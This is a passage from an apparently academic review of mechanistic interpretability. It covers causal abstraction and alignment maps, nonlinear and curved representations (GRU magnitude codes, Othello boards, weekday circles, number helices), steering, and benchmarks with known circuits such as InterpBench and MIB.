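A perfect score doesn't show what a block contains either. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". A block of 256 rotated coordinates behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation within such blocks isolated a part that held the identity of the first word, with 97–98% accuracy. Apparently, the block stored the two words and the model compared them later. The same check on the equality network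 had only chance accuracy, which suggests that its block holds the relation.

### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map to be any invertible function, not just a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates what this permits with a circuit that solves the equality task using two intermediate bits. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the circuit outputs D₂. The circuit never computes V₂ separately, and D₁ has no effect on the output.

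Another map keeps D₁ as V₁ and sets V₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. This recovers V₂ correctly on every input. On the base (A, B, C, C), both bits are 0, so the map gives V₁ = 0 and V₂ = 1. Setting V₁ to 1 and mapping back gives D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, so the circuit outputs true, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also matches the algorithm, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. However, the map performs the comparison of V₁ with V₂, which the circuit never does.

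No rotation could do this. Under a rotation, the swap shifts the bits by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. Suppose D₁ is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, and D₂ is the same in both. The algorithm then requires D₂ to rise if it started at 0 and fall if it started at 1. The difference between source and base is the same in both cases, so the shift is too, and it can't both raise and lower D₂.

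Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can always be made to work in this way. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map gives perfect accuracy, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, that one could count through. This is true of texts and digital images.
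2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to match each variable to its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

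Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 if one ignores rounding. They expect the third assumption to hold in practice, though it can fail in some language models with large vocabularies.

The map built in the proof works like a lookup table. Only countably many activations occur at a given layer, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation new coordinates, any one of which identifies it. Suppose the base activation becomes (0.31, 0.12) and the source activation becomes (0.77, 0.58), where the first coordinate stands for V₁ and the second is spare. Copying V₁ from the source into the base produces (0.77, 0.12). The first number identifies the source and the second identifies the base, so they determine what the algorithm would output after the swap.

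The inverse of the map now has to turn (0.77, 0.12) back into an activation. No ordinary input produces that pair in this construction, so the inverse can send it to any activation not already taken. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give the required answer. Because networks are continuous, all activations close enough to that one give the same answer. There are uncountably many of these, so an unused one is always available. Repeating this for every possible swap, layer by layer, gives perfect accuracy.

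Such a map contains the algorithm's output for every swap, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. It also puts no limit on how irregular the map can be.

### Trained, untrained and incapable networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested how much of this happens with trained maps. Their nonlinear maps were reversible networks, which are invertible by design and become more flexible as layers are added or widened. On the equality task, rotations again worked much worse in the third layer, while a ten-layer nonlinear map was close to perfect in all three layers. A researcher using rotations would conclude that the two equalities are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later, but would see no difference between layers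 with the nonlinear map.

The most flexible maps also scored above 80% on networks with random weights. They were tested on vectors that weren't used to train them, so memorization can't explain these scores. The maps must have learned something close to an equality test and applied it to the information that a random layer passes on.

The exception was the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. When trained on 1,000 examples, the nonlinear map reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but when trained on 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples.

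That explanation leaves out what the network contributes. Sutter and colleagues also measured the smallest distance between activations in a large sample. For inputs that agreed on both equalities, it was 0.00057 in the first layer and 0.00033 in the third. For inputs that differed on at least one equality, it was 0.011 and 0.015. The second distance is thus about 19 times the first in the first layer and 45 times in the third, compared with about 2 times for the raw inputs. The network still distinguishes different first objects, but the differences between them shrink relative to those that mark the equalities, and a map needs more capacity to use them. In this one case, the difficulty of alignment seems to reflect how the network treats the information.

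They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name-completion task described earlier, in which the model must identify who receives the gift. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and the map could use half the coordinates in the model's middle layer. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training, yet nonlinear maps aligned them with the algorithm. With random weights, models of all four sizes aligned perfectly.

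### What a simpler map is evidence of

The most informative experiment tested the 410-million-parameter model at different stages of training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. Rotations were nearly perfect only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

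A plausible explanation is that the map has to compute whatever the network has not. A random network contains the information about the names but doesn't compare them, so the map has to make the comparison. Once the network makes it, the map only has to find the result. An eight-layer map is about equally likely to succeed on a trained and an untrained network, but a one-layer map is much more likely to succeed on the trained one. Success alone is therefore not evidence, but the complexity a map needs can be, when compared with the complexity needed for a random network of the same design.

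The comparison has several weaknesses. A map can be made more complex with more layers, wider layers or a larger block, and a ranking by one of these measures may not hold under another. A search also gives only an upper limit on the complexity needed. For the random 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps, then suddenly dropped, so someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the map was too simple. Sutter and colleagues also trained five versions of the 410-million-parameter model from different random seeds. For one of them, they found no alignment even with complex maps, although that version had learned the task. They suspect the map was poorly trained.

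Training can also make alignment harder. The two smallest Pythia models aligned less well after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the relevant information harder for the map to extract. A map's complexity depends on both how accessible the input information is and how much of the algorithm the network carries out.

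The larger problem is that a researcher usually wants to know whether the network uses this algorithm or a different one for the same task, and a trained network may be easier to align than a random one with either. Sutter and colleagues studied two such algorithms in their experiments on the distributive law. The task is to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c each record whether a pair of vectors match. This is equivalent to "b and (a or c)". They trained one network to store the two "and" results in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to store b and the result of "a or c" there. They then tested both algorithms on both networks at that layer.

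| Network trained to use | Rotation, right algorithm | Rotation, wrong algorithm | Nonlinear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| b and (a or c) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm, but the ten-layer nonlinear map did not. To use complexity as evidence here, one would compare the simplest map that works for each algorithm on the same network. Comparing with a random network would add little. The test also favored rotations, because training had put each variable in its own neurons. If a network stored its variables in a curved arrangement, the rotation test could fail for the algorithm it used.

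### The earlier debate about probes

Researchers had argued over the same trade-off when probes were the main tool of interpretability. A simple probe may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a powerful probe may compute the label itself. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved and present their result as a new form of it. A flexible alignment map can also compute what it is supposed to find, although researchers had hoped that interventions would avoid this problem because they change what the network does instead of only reading from it.

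John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones. A probe that does well on both has enough capacity to memorize, so its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the representation. The equivalent for an alignment map is to train it to make the network produce arbitrary outputs after a swap, as in the *CausalGym* experiments on single directions. But this control measures memorization, and the maps that aligned random networks on the equality task had learned a rule that worked on new vectors. Those maps might do badly on arbitrary outputs even though they, rather than the network, compute the equalities.

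In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length, which is the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A good encoding shortens the message, but its length must also account for describing the probe. In one version, the probe learns from the labels sent so far and predicts the next ones, and every error lengthens the message. A probe that needs many examples therefore scores badly even if it eventually predicts every label correctly.

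Description length would distinguish between alignment maps that reach the same final accuracy. The map for the random 31-million-parameter Pythia trained on 256 swaps per step and had processed about 1.5 million swaps when its loss dropped. Its errors on all those swaps would add to its description length, so a map whose loss dropped after a few thousand swaps would have a much shorter description. Description length combines complexity and learnability in one number, but that number still depends on which maps the researcher trains and how. Other researchers have instead reported the best accuracy at each level of complexity, as Sutter and colleagues' training curves effectively do.

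### Restricting the map

The most direct reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, and most studies do. One argument is that later layers can easily read a variable that lies along fixed directions, so the network is more likely to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also wrote in 2025 that they knew of no case in which interventions had confirmed a nonlinearly encoded variable in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks provide a counterexample to the general rule, and a method that assumes linear encoding can't test whether encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear hypothesis because of their training curves, but admit that they can't formally justify the inference.

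Linear maps can have this problem too. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on random networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. The rotations achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but accuracy rose as the layer became orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A very wide random layer computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, and a rotation can select a useful mixture of them. A linear map is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer, and a random network of the same width is a useful control.

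A linear search can fail for several reasons. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in two versions of a model that adds four-digit numbers. Swapping the best block changed the answer to the predicted one in 1.6% of new problems for one version and 12.5% for the other. The model may not store the carry as a separate variable there, or may store it nonlinearly. The search may also have missed it, since the swap succeeded about as rarely on the problems used to choose the block (3.1% and 9.4%).

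### Demanding generalization

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction in a different way. They place the theorem in a tradition of triviality arguments. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. The new theorem is stronger because its maps meet this requirement, in that every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

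They accept that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, and that the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict what happens on untested inputs. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, once they can tell up from down. An alignment built from parts that don't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect such generalization.

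Sutter and colleagues ran one test of this kind. In their main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When they trained and tested the map on separate sets of names, they could no longer align the random model, even with complex maps. For the fully trained model, the nonlinear map still gave perfect accuracy and the rotation did reasonably well. Changing the names therefore distinguished two networks that had looked the same. The result also shows that the nonlinear map had found something real in the trained model, which researchers would have dismissed if they had ruled out nonlinear maps.

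How much a generalization test shows depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The map for the random language model still passed on new sentences with familiar names. The map for the random equality network passed on new vectors, because it had learned a rule that holds for any vectors of that kind. Passing such a test rules out a map that has memorized its answers, but not one that computes the variable correctly on its own. Ruling that out still requires a limit on the map's complexity or a comparison with a random network.

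One could also require that the swapped activations resemble ones the network produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies how far such activations drift from natural ones and connects the drift with accuracy on new data. This requirement would exclude some interventions that succeed through inactive pathways, like those described for activation patching. It would not exclude the theorem's maps, because near any natural activation that clearly gives the required answer there are unused activations that also give it, and the map can send a swap to one of those.

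### Many explanations for one network

Even with a reasonable restriction on the alignment map, the best alignment may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several different subspaces of it. The second finding affects how to interpret measurements of difficulty. If V₁ aligns with two separate blocks, the network may hold two copies of V₁, or intervening on one of the blocks may work through a route the network doesn't normally use. The size of the smaller block doesn't distinguish these cases.

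The first finding means that a map's complexity is not very informative unless the algorithm is fixed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is a valid interpretation of itself, with a map that changes nothing. That map is as simple as possible, but the "algorithm" is as complicated as the circuit. Between this extreme and the theorem's lookup table, a researcher can often simplify the map by complicating the algorithm, for instance by adding a variable for each exception the network makes. A comparison of two proposed algorithms should therefore count each algorithm's complexity as well as its map's.

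## Encodings that linear interventions cannot reach

Rotations, linear erasure and steering vectors all assume that a network encodes information along fixed directions. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes the weak version of this linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode some or many features along directions, from the strong version, that they encode all or nearly all features that way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding many linear encodings doesn't rule out nonlinear ones.

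If the strong version is false, a linear edit can fail even when the information is all in one place and the search is perfect. That failure would look the same as one caused by redundancy or a poor search. Researchers were able to distinguish these causes in experiments on small recurrent networks.

### Tokens stored at different magnitudes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single state vector. After reading a sequence, the network had to write it out, with each token it wrote becoming its next input. The state vector must therefore contain the whole sequence when writing begins, and the study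 examined how it encodes the token at each position.

Csordás and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that each position has its own linear subspace. They used a variant of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates each position gets. They swapped the values in the subspaces of about half the positions with those from a second sequence, and counted a success only if the network produced exactly the predicted mixture of the two sequences.

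This failed in the smaller networks, so they tried a subspace for each pair of neighboring tokens. Storing pairs would help a network that receives its own output, because it could look up the pair that starts with the token it just wrote and then write the second token. The table gives the accuracy of these two edits and of the third one they tried.

| Size of the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
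|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network repeats the sequence | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap a subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap a subspace per pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit a token at its magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues' third hypothesis was that the smaller networks mark a token's position by its magnitude. They proposed this after looking at the networks' gates, which set how much of each coordinate a new token overwrites. In a network of size 1,024, the gates closed sharply and at different times, which reserves some coordinates for each position. In a network of size 64, the gates all closed gradually and together, so each token entered the same coordinates, but more weakly than the token before it.

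They also built a toy model in which each token has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. Suppose there are only two symbols, A = +1 and B = −1, and the state is a single number. The sequence ABB becomes

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44.

The sign of this number gives the first token, because the later tokens can shift the number by at most 0.56, which is less than the first token's 1. The sign is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second token is B. Adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is B too. A GRU can do this subtraction when it receives the token it has just written.

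Suppose a researcher wants to copy the second token of BAA, whose state is −0.44, into ABB, whose state is 0.44. The result should be AAB, whose state is 1 + 0.4 − 0.16 = 1.24. Because the state has only one direction, copying the value along it gives −0.44, which encodes the whole source sequence. Adding 0.4 × (A − B) = 0.8 to the state of ABB gives the correct value, 1.24.

A longer state vector doesn't solve the problem if every position uses the same vectors. Let E(x) be the vector for symbol x and s_j the scale at position j. The component of the state along any direction w is then

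s₁ w·E(x₁) + s₂ w·E(x₂) + s₃ w·E(x₃) + …

If a direction w distinguishes A from B at the first position, it also distinguishes them at the second, 0.4 times as strongly. Every useful direction therefore mixes information from all the positions.

This code is still linear in one sense. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish the claim that activations are linear combinations of features from the claim that a linear decoder can recover those features. If "A at position 2" counts as a feature, the magnitude code satisfies the first claim but not the second. The successful edit adds a vector, as steering does, but choosing that vector requires knowing which token is already there, and a subspace swap has to work without that knowledge. Reading the token requires first removing the tokens stored at larger magnitudes.

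### What made the failed search informative

The subspace swaps failed in the smaller networks, even though the information had to be in the vector that Csordás and colleagues searched. These networks repeat the sequences correctly and have no other memory. To check whether their search worked on small networks, the researchers trained control networks that didn't receive their own output while writing. In control networks of size 64, swapping pair subspaces succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 1% in the original networks of that size.

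The control is uninformative at size 48, where the search succeeded only 18% of the time but the control networks also performed poorly on the task. The claim that the smallest networks lack linear subspaces therefore depends more on the other evidence.

In the original networks of size 64, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences and a small MLP recovered 4%, while a probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%. The edit's accuracy fell to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that let it learn how scale changes with position.

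The first test in the table is harder than the others because it changes several tokens at once instead of one, but that can't explain why the swaps almost never worked. If errors on each token are independent, an edit that works 87% of the time on one token should work about 66% of the time on three.

The magnitude edit works just as well in the largest networks, where each position does have a subspace, so its success alone is weak evidence about which code a network uses. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the larger networks' gates because it learns a separate scale for each coordinate. The results are more informative at size 64, where the edit succeeded 87% of the time in the original networks but only 41% of the time in the controls, which seem to store pairs linearly.

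A likely reason for the magnitude code is that 64 dimensions are too few to give each of the 270 combinations of nine positions and 30 symbols a clearly separate direction, whereas the magnitude code needs only 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models have a similar shortage of dimensions, since they encode an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream. But the researchers tested only GRUs, and the code is better suited to tasks that read a sequence in order than to tasks that need any item at any time.

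### Choosing the right variable for an Othello board

A linear edit can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data included no description of the board or the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves, with an error rate of 0.01% when trained on random legal games.

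They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. To edit the board, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe gave the desired board, and repeated this at successive layers. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

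Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas those for black and white had reached about 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures, from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

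The edits also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a vector to the residual stream. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the errors. These averaged 2.72 without an edit, 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear method and 0.10 with the added vectors. However, they had to add the vectors at enough layers. They suggest that otherwise information from earlier layers remains available, or later layers repair the change.

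The relation between the two sets of labels explains the earlier failure. If m is +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and t is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, then a disc is black exactly when mt = +1. Color is a product of two signs, like the label that linear erasure could not detect. A network can have a direction for m and another for t without having one for color. If a researcher used only positions with Black to move, t would be constant and a linear probe for color should work.

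So the difficulty of editing the board representation reflected the researchers' choice of variable. In hindsight, ownership is the natural choice, because legal moves depend on which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also imagine a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects, a quantity used in Newton's law of gravity. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly.

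The magnitude code is harder to make linear by relabeling. Its state is linear in the weighted sum of all the tokens, but the network has to write the tokens one by one, so treating the sum as the encoded variable does not remove the nonlinear step.

### Days on a circle, numbers on a helix

Other encodings lie in a linear subspace but need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models represent the days of the week in order around one circle and the months in order around another. They tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to continue prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

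If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are at equal steps around the circle, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Copying only the first coordinate from a Tuesday run into a Monday run gives (0.62, 0), which is equally far from Tuesday and Sunday, so one direction isn't enough. Copying both coordinates gives Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues set the two circle coordinates to those of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. The two coordinates are therefore nearly sufficient to specify the day. However, they averaged the rest because it might hold backup information about the original day, so the experiment doesn't show that changing only those coordinates would be enough.

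Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more complicated shape for the numbers from 0 to 99. They modeled the activation for a number a as a linear function of a itself and of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, for example, and the one with period 2 tracks whether a is even. The circles and the straight component together form a generalized helix described by nine functions of a.

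They tested the helix in GPT-J by patching a point from the fitted helix into addition problems with a different first number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full activation and 6.13 for its first nine principal components, the directions of greatest variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers. But principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, which suggests that the model's representation of numbers has further structure.

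Describing a single number's position on the helix takes nine functions, because the curve bends through several planes. A researcher who found that an edit needed about nine directions might therefore infer several variables or redundant copies, when there is one variable with a curved encoding.

Whether circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that whether features are one-dimensional matters less than whether they combine by addition and whether scaling a feature changes its intensity. A circle can have both properties. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The magnitude code lacks the second property, because shrinking A's vector from 1 to 0.4 moves A from the first position to the second.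 Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features, but that encodings without these properties would reopen many basic questions.

### Straight and curved paths

Ordinary steering moves an activation along a straight line, even when the natural activations lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026). They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

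The most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday on the curve from Monday to Thursday. Probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors on straight paths, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the model's output distributions differed from those it produces without intervention.

| Total distance from natural outputs | Curved path | Straight path |
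|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved and straight paths start and end at the same activations, so comparing them doesn't show that curved steering can reach an answer that linear steering can't. A researcher who wants to change the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday can add the difference between the average activations for those two days. Adding a third of the vector from Monday to Thursday doesn't produce Tuesday. Some of the curve's advantage is also built in, because it passes near the average activation for each intermediate answer.

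Wurgaft and colleagues ran a stronger test in the opposite direction. They started from a smooth path through the model's natural output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was much looser for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

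The jumps also suggest that the weekday encoding isn't just a flat circle whose angle gives the day. A straight line across such a circle from Monday to Thursday still passes through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, in order, although its midpoint is only about 0.22 of a radius from the center. Either the signal becomes too weak there, or the curve uses extra dimensions. The second explanation is plausible because the experiments used layer 28 of 32, where the model may already be preparing a separate output for each day.

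In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that steering along a straight line can also change a variable that was meant to stay fixed. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match the distribution's mean and standard deviation. They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 toward 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Halfway along the straight line, the standard deviation of the predictions was much larger, while steering along a fitted curve mostly preserved it. The two studies share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

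Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves to natural activations could also help rule out the unrestricted alignment maps that make any algorithm fit. But their method requires knowing in advance how a concept's values are ordered, and they tested it only where the answer names the concept directly. Nobody yet knows whether refusal or flattery has a comparable curve.

### Clamping a few dimensions

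Even when a linear edit controls a behavior, much of the computation may lie outside the dimensions the edit changes. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained recurrent networks to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to work out its own position by adding up its speed over time.

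The first two principal components of the network's activity traced a loop that corresponded to locations on the track. Hawes and Nolan clamped these components, holding them at chosen values while the network ran. The agent stopped everywhere on the track when the values came from just before or inside the reward zone, and never stopped when they came from far away.

Two dimensions were therefore enough to direct the behavior, but not to perform the task well. The agent needed the first 15 components to earn the reward on more than 99% of trials, and more than 35 when it moved at speeds it had not encountered in training. Clamping the sixth component lowered performance on trials without a cue by 93%, even though that component accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in activity and clamping it barely affected how well a decoder could read the agent's location.

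Hawes and Nolan traced part of the remaining computation to the network's weights. They split the matrix of recurrent weights into a sum of simple components, ordered by strength. The two strongest mostly generated the location signal. With only the five strongest, the network earned more than 75% of rewards at familiar speeds, but it needed at least 224 to exceed 99%. When the speed changed for a single step, the location signal became inaccurate. The full network corrected the error on the next step, but the error remained when only the two strongest components were kept.

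The dominant dimensions were also a poor guide to which neurons to edit. Hawes and Nolan could shift the stopping place by manipulating fewer than 2% of the neurons when they selected neurons by their effect on behavior, but they needed larger groups when they selected neurons by their weight in the principal components.

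## Testing cost measures on networks whose encoding is known

Researchers who find that they must intervene on four attention heads to remove a behavior usually cannot independently check whether four components carry the underlying representation. One solution is to take the same measurements on a network whose encoding is already known. If a measure of intervention difficulty tracks encoding, it should give different values for networks that encode the same information differently.

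### A microprocessor with transistors removed

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level, and a simulator reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviors. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

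Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped one or two games. Jonas and Kording consider it grossly misleading to call a transistor whose removal stops only *Donkey Kong* a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and what one of them does for one game is unlikely to generalize to others.

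Each game can therefore be removed by disabling a single transistor. But *Donkey Kong* differs from *Pitfall* in its program, which the processor reads from memory. Every lesion damaged the processor, not the program, so the ease of removing a game isn't evidence about how either game is encoded. The 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter are also ambiguous, because some may be idle while a game starts and others may have a substitute.

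Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their simulator was too slow to play the games, so they tested only startup. They accept that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one piece of arithmetic. They also agree that brains are far more redundant than processors, but argue that a method should work on a simple processor before anyone trusts it on a brain. The chip's lack of redundancy seriously limits its use for testing cost measures. More than 40% of its transistors are individually essential, so it is a poor test of whether a measure can detect backup copies.

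### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers can also build a neural network that implements an algorithm they have chosen, so they know its mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a program written in RASP, a language for the operations transformers can perform, into a working transformer. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero.

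Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from compiled programs and one a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network, made the same interchange interventions on the algorithm and the network, and penalized any difference in output. This still allows unassigned parts to influence the answer, so they also penalized any change in the answer when they swapped the activations of an unassigned part. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed every test of both kinds on the validation data.

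When Gupta and colleagues later replaced components' outputs with their averages, only the planted components had an effect. With zeros, other components had an effect too, and the researchers say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely true. A simpler explanation is that their training lets an unassigned component add a constant to the output, which zero ablation removes. The number of components that have an effect therefore depends on the replacement value, even when researchers designed the circuit themselves.

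*MIB* uses a similar model with a known IOI circuit to compare methods of finding circuits. The first score in the table below is the probability that a method ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it. The second score comes from ordinary GPT-2 small, whose true circuit is unknown. It compares the full model with circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of its connections, and is lower when small circuits reproduce the model's preference between the two names. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

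| Method | Ranking of true connections (higher is better) | Mismatch with GPT-2's behavior (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, replacements from a changed input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection separately gave the best small circuits in GPT-2 but ranked the true connections worse than chance in the model with the known circuit. EAP with mean replacements did the opposite. These results come from different models, and *MIB* suggests that separate patching may have performed worse because it used fewer examples. Still, a method can evidently find a small set of connections that works without finding the right ones.

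*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 small. One method's circuit scored a perfect 1.000 for preserving the behavior when everything outside it was set to zero, but its 15 top-ranked components included none of the 15 reference heads. Those heads also came from intervention experiments, so the mismatch doesn't show which analysis is right.

The mismatch score is close to a cost measure, because it is low when few connections are enough. But *MIB* uses it to compare methods on the same network, and testing a cost measure requires comparing networks with different encodings. InterpBench doesn't provide these either, because Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to one head, MLP or layer and didn't also train a version of a circuit with redundant copies.

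### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test the criterion for success. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered ten InterpBench circuits and four published circuits from pretrained models by replacing some of each circuit's components with components from outside it, keeping the circuit the same size.

They then replaced the signals from everything outside each circuit and scored the circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. On new prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, for one task, a correct answer), always using activations from other prompts as the replacements. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked when the one with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

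When the score also used activations from other prompts, it misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. Scoring with zeros was often much worse. On one InterpBench task, it misranked 71.7% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the circuit that scored better matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other, on average.

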